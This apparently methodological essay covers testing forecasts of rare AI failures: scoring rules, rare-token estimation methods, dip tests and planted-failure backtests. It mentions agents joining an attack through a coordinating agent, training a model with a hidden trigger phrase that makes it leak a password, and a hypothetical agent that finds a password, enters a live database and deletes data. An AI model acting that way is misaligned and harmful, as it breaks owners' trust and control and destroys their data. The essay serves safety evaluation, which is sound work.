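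Influence was uneven too. One agent became a coordinator, and while it was active it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 49%) had at some point received work that traced back to it. Yet an average over 1,200 agents would give the coordinator almost no weight.

The incident may have been a cascade like Granovetter's, in which the agents with impossible tasks had the lowest thresholds and the others followed. But the same participation figures could arise if agents joined because they had the same problem, because the coordinator gave them work, or because the attack was the board's main project when they arrived. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and describes those agents as often unreliable.

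One incident in one group cannot establish a threshold law, because researchers would need many comparable groups with different numbers of early participants to estimate a threshold. Without the coordinator, the attack might never have grown so large, or another agent might have taken over the role within hours.

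## How can the reliability of such a forecast be tested?

Anyone can adjust a curve or an alarm threshold until it matches results they already know. A forecast earns trust by predicting results its maker had not seen. A fair test has six steps:

1. Define the event, the cases it could occur in and the way to detect it. Otherwise the forecaster can redefine success afterwards.
2. Freeze the forecast and the scoring rule, and record both publicly. This step, called preregistration, prevents quiet adjustments once results arrive.
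3. Hold out the largest scale or the latest model. A method may fill gaps between known models well and still fail beyond them.
4. Make the same forecast with a simple baseline, such as "no change", to find out whether the method adds anything to an obvious guess.
5. Score both forecasts by the frozen rule, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure.
6. Publish the misses along with the successes, because a reader who sees only successes can't tell skill from luck.

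### Definitions and held-out models

A definition fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Howe forecast when small models would learn to copy repeated text, and first dated the ability to the point where it reached half of its maximum in each run. In one series of public models, an unusually high value late in training inflated the maximum and so distorted the date. Howe then switched to a fixed level that a run had to reach at two checks in a row.

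OpenAI could test its frozen forecasts on a new model within weeks. A forecaster who can't wait for a new model can backtest by forecasting recent models using only data from older ones. If the available models have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, hiding the 4-billion-parameter model tests only interpolation. Hiding the 16-billion-parameter model tests extrapolation across one doubling, which is little evidence about a planned model ten times larger.

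*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a backtest from outside AI, covering 2005 to 2023, in which each method made 2,393 predictions about which technological capabilities would advance. The baseline used four predictors based on past advances. Adding twenty indicators about products made the ranking of capabilities worse in most years, and the higher predicted probabilities turned out to be too high. Without the baseline for comparison, the added indicators might have seemed to help.

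The held-out cases should also differ from the known ones in the way future cases will. In experiments on grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples, Howe combined several signals into an alarm that gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new random seeds. Testing on new seeds alone would have missed a weakness in the alarm. It failed when Howe intervened in the training, because the intervention changed the signals that had prevented false alarms.

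Backtests have a weakness that no choice of held-out data removes. The researcher usually knows roughly what happened, and may choose predictors accordingly.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the true probability. The two best-known proper rules for yes-or-no events are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

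Brier score = average of (f − o)²

logarithmic score = average of −log f when the event happens and −log(1 − f) when it doesn't

Lower scores are better for both in this form. The table uses natural logarithms and gives the expected scores for an event with a true rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001000 | infinite |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001000 | 0.0093 |
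| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.001000 | 0.0082 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001080 | 0.0146 |

Someone who always forecasts zero gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.001, the same as someone who forecasts twice the true rate. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a similar example, in which the score ranks a forecast of zero above one of 25% for an event with a 10% chance. This is because the score depends on the absolute difference between probabilities, which is tiny when both are small.

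The logarithmic score depends on the ratios between probabilities, so it separates these forecasts far better. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. But it penalises a forecast of zero only if the event occurs. If the event's true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 independent cases has a 37% chance of containing no event, in which case a forecast of zero gets a perfect score under both rules.

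*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) reports that some statisticians consider an infinite penalty too harsh, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. For failures of AI systems, the harsh penalty seems mostly useful, because a forecast of zero often means only that a small test found nothing, and the forecaster can avoid the penalty by stating a small positive probability.

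No scoring rule can make up for having too few events. Even with ten independent rare events, the relative standard error of the observed rate is about 32%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the observed rate to 1.8 times it. So a forecast could match the observed rate exactly and still be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

### Scoring estimates of one in a billion

The choice of scoring rule can change which method ranks best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines this on Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most probable next token. The target tokens had rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

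They found a problem with each of the usual scores. Ordinary squared error depends almost entirely on the most common events. Squared error on a logarithmic scale is not proper, and it is undefined when a method's estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's preferred score, the Itakura–Saito loss, is proper but becomes infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. A developer estimating an unknown rate can't make that adjustment, so the adjusted scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice.

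Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

loss = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The constant α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Multiplying each loss by q^(α − 2) allows comparison between events of different rarity, because a tenfold error then counts about equally at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The rarest events can also be given extra weight.

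At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss if ε is zero, the penalty for the low estimate is 4.8 times as large. It is about 170 times as large when both estimates are off by a factor of 1,000.

Their new sampling method is a form of splitting that works on the network's internal activity just before the output:

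1. Record this activity for 65,536 random inputs and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to it.
2. Start with 2,000 of the recorded patterns. Score each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest competitor.
3. Keep the top 40% and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
4. Change each copy by many small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that takes the score below the current cut-off.
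5. Repeat from the scoring until the target token is ahead, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

With 40% surviving each time, about 23 rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.

The main competing method, by Wu and Hilton, splits each activity pattern into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if the parts were independent. The table shows the average loss over eight kinds of input for three small models.

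| Layers in model | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting does better than recombination, or about as well, when the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but much worse when it penalises underestimates more. Recombination usually overestimates, which is penalised only lightly at α = 2, whereas splitting sometimes produces a severe underestimate. Two importance-sampling methods that search through actual inputs did much worse than either at α = 1.5, with average losses from 225 to 707, because they often found no suitable input and returned zero.

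The comparison seems fair to the rival method, since Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in its public code that had made its results worse. But the reference rates are uncertain. They come from about 4.3 billion inputs, so a one-in-a-billion token appears about four times, and its estimated rate has a relative standard error of 48%. Without the tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, splitting no longer had a consistent advantage at α = 1.5. It still did better on all three models for tokens rarer than about 1 in 2 million, but worse on two of the three for more common tokens.

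Repeating the splitting method would not reveal its errors, because five runs on the same token typically agreed to within a factor of about 1.3, while the errors on different tokens were often far larger. These errors seem to come from the fitted distribution. On the hardest kind of input, one of 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with a heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 11 of 12 with a normal distribution. The method is also slow, taking nearly seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with just over a second for recombination. All the models had at most four layers and the inputs were random tokens, so the methods may rank differently on large models and real prompts.

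Yang and colleagues instead count each zero estimate as an infinite error but report the 95th percentile of errors over repeated estimates, so a method can return zero up to about 5% of the time without affecting the result. Their score suits a developer who wants to know how far off a typical estimate will be, while Parulekar and Liu's suits one who can say how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Either way, the developer should choose the penalty before seeing the estimates.

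### Matching the check to the failure

When an ability appears to jump, forecasters should measure it with several metrics, because the scoring rule may have caused the jump. They should still score the forecast on the measure users care about, even if a smoother one is easier to predict.

Clusters of training runs call for many random seeds and a test for more than one peak. Hartigan's dip test compares F(x), the share of runs that score x or less, with every distribution G that has a single peak:

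dip = the smallest value, over all single-peaked G, of the largest gap between F(x) and G(x)

Researchers judge whether a dip is larger than chance would produce by comparing it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. The cut-off therefore depends on the number of runs, though *Z-Dip* (2025) proposes a standardised dip with one cut-off for all sample sizes.

A common alternative is to check whether two bell curves fit the scores better than one. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a biology paper, warns that this method often finds two groups when the data form a single skewed group. The dip test avoids that mistake but is less likely to detect real groups. In *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters* (2010), the dip test gave 90% confidence that the Milky Way's star clusters form two groups,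 while a test based on bell curves gave 99.998%.

The dip test is weakest when one cluster is small. If two clusters are very tight, the dip equals half the smaller cluster's share of the runs. That is 0.25 for an even split but 0.025 when 5% of runs fail. A developer who wants to find rare failed runs should also plot the individual scores, where ten failures among 200 successes would be obvious.

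Testing a method that forecasts the tail requires failures whose true rate is known. A tester can plant them, for example by training a model to leak a password whenever a certain phrase appears and putting that phrase in one prompt in 10,000. The forecasting team gets 1,000 prompts without being told about the phrase, and the tester compares its forecast with the model's actual failure rate on 100,000. Repeating this with different phrases and rates would show how often the method misses a rare kind of prompt, which is the most dangerous error in tail forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, which included rare optimised attacks, worked similarly. However, planted failures may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

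Natural failures can be used instead if they are common enough to count. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied a model fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. Usually, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model made the insecure mistake even once in 2,000 attempts, so a test of that size couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped.

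The researchers then applied the fine-tuning's effect on token probabilities in reverse, continuing past the original model until 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. They used the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how fast the failure rate was changing, and extrapolated back to the original and fine-tuned models. Across 41 such targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, some of which needed hundreds of thousands of attempts. This is good evidence that the method works for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000, but weaker evidence for much rarer failures, because the extrapolation assumes a steady trend. Reichherzer and colleagues say that part of the close agreement in their main example was luck.

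Early warnings need to be checked for interval coverage and false-alarm rate. A forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome about 90% of the time, but their width matters too, because a very wide interval almost always contains the outcome. In Howe's first test, the 90% intervals contained all 15 outcomes, which is still compatible with a true coverage of only 82%. Howe set a pass mark of 7 out of 10 for the next two tests. Intervals with a true coverage of 60% would pass such a test 38% of the time, although Howe's results of 10 and 9 were well above the mark.

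To measure false alarms, researchers need runs in which the ability never appears. Howe made such runs by removing all repetition from the training text or by using one-layer models, which can't form the mechanism behind the ability. A run that stopped too early doesn't count, because the ability might have appeared with more training. Howe's combined signal gave no false alarms in ten runs designed to trigger them, but with so few runs, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 26%.

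When dangerous abilities are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low, as with a judge used to detect rare harmful answers. If one run in 100 develops a dangerous ability, and an alarm catches every such run but also goes off in 5% of the others, about five alarms in six will be false.

### Testing on the same public models

Researchers have tested many forecasting methods on the same few families of public models, such as Pythia and OLMo. If they try 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of seeming to work, at least one will probably seem to work (64%, if the methods are independent). The same problem arises when 20 teams try one method each and only teams that seem to succeed publish.

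Holding out part of the data helps only while that part stays unused. Parulekar and Liu developed their method on four kinds of input and fixed its design before trying the other four, though their headline averages combine all eight. Once later researchers have read those results and improved the method, the second four are no longer a fresh test. New training runs provide a better test, especially if they produce models that did not exist when the forecaster fixed the rule.

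A public record of failures also helps readers judge how many attempts preceded a success. Howe stated in advance which results would count against the claims, and reports that four of those results occurred. A dated record can't prove that nobody tried the rule privately first, so a replication by another team would be stronger evidence.

### Events that have never occurred

None of these checks can directly validate a forecast of an event that has never happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance per year, another gives it 0.1%, and ten years pass without one. The probability of that outcome was about 90% under the first forecast and 99% under the second, so the record is only weak evidence for the second, even though the forecasts differ tenfold.

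Developers can test the forecasting method on less serious events that do occur, such as an agent deleting a test file instead of a company's database. Accurate forecasts of these events support the forecast of the more serious one only if both kinds of event arise in the same way. Parulekar and Liu advise treating estimates from their method as diagnostic evidence to combine with other tests, not as a guarantee of safety.

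A developer can also divide the event into steps and test each one separately. Suppose an agent has to find a password, use it to enter a live database and then delete the data. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. The developer could start 10,000 simulated attempts at each step and expect about 100 successes in each. Multiplying the three success rates would then estimate the probability of the whole sequence with a relative standard error of about 17%. Measuring the whole sequence directly with similar precision would take more than 30 million attempts.

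The calculation's accuracy depends on how realistic the starting points are. An agent that a tester places inside the database may behave differently from one that broke in by itself, because agents that complete the earlier steps may be more willing to go further. The estimate also covers only the route the developer listed. If an agent could delete the data without a password, the true risk would be higher than the estimate, however precisely the developer measured the three steps.
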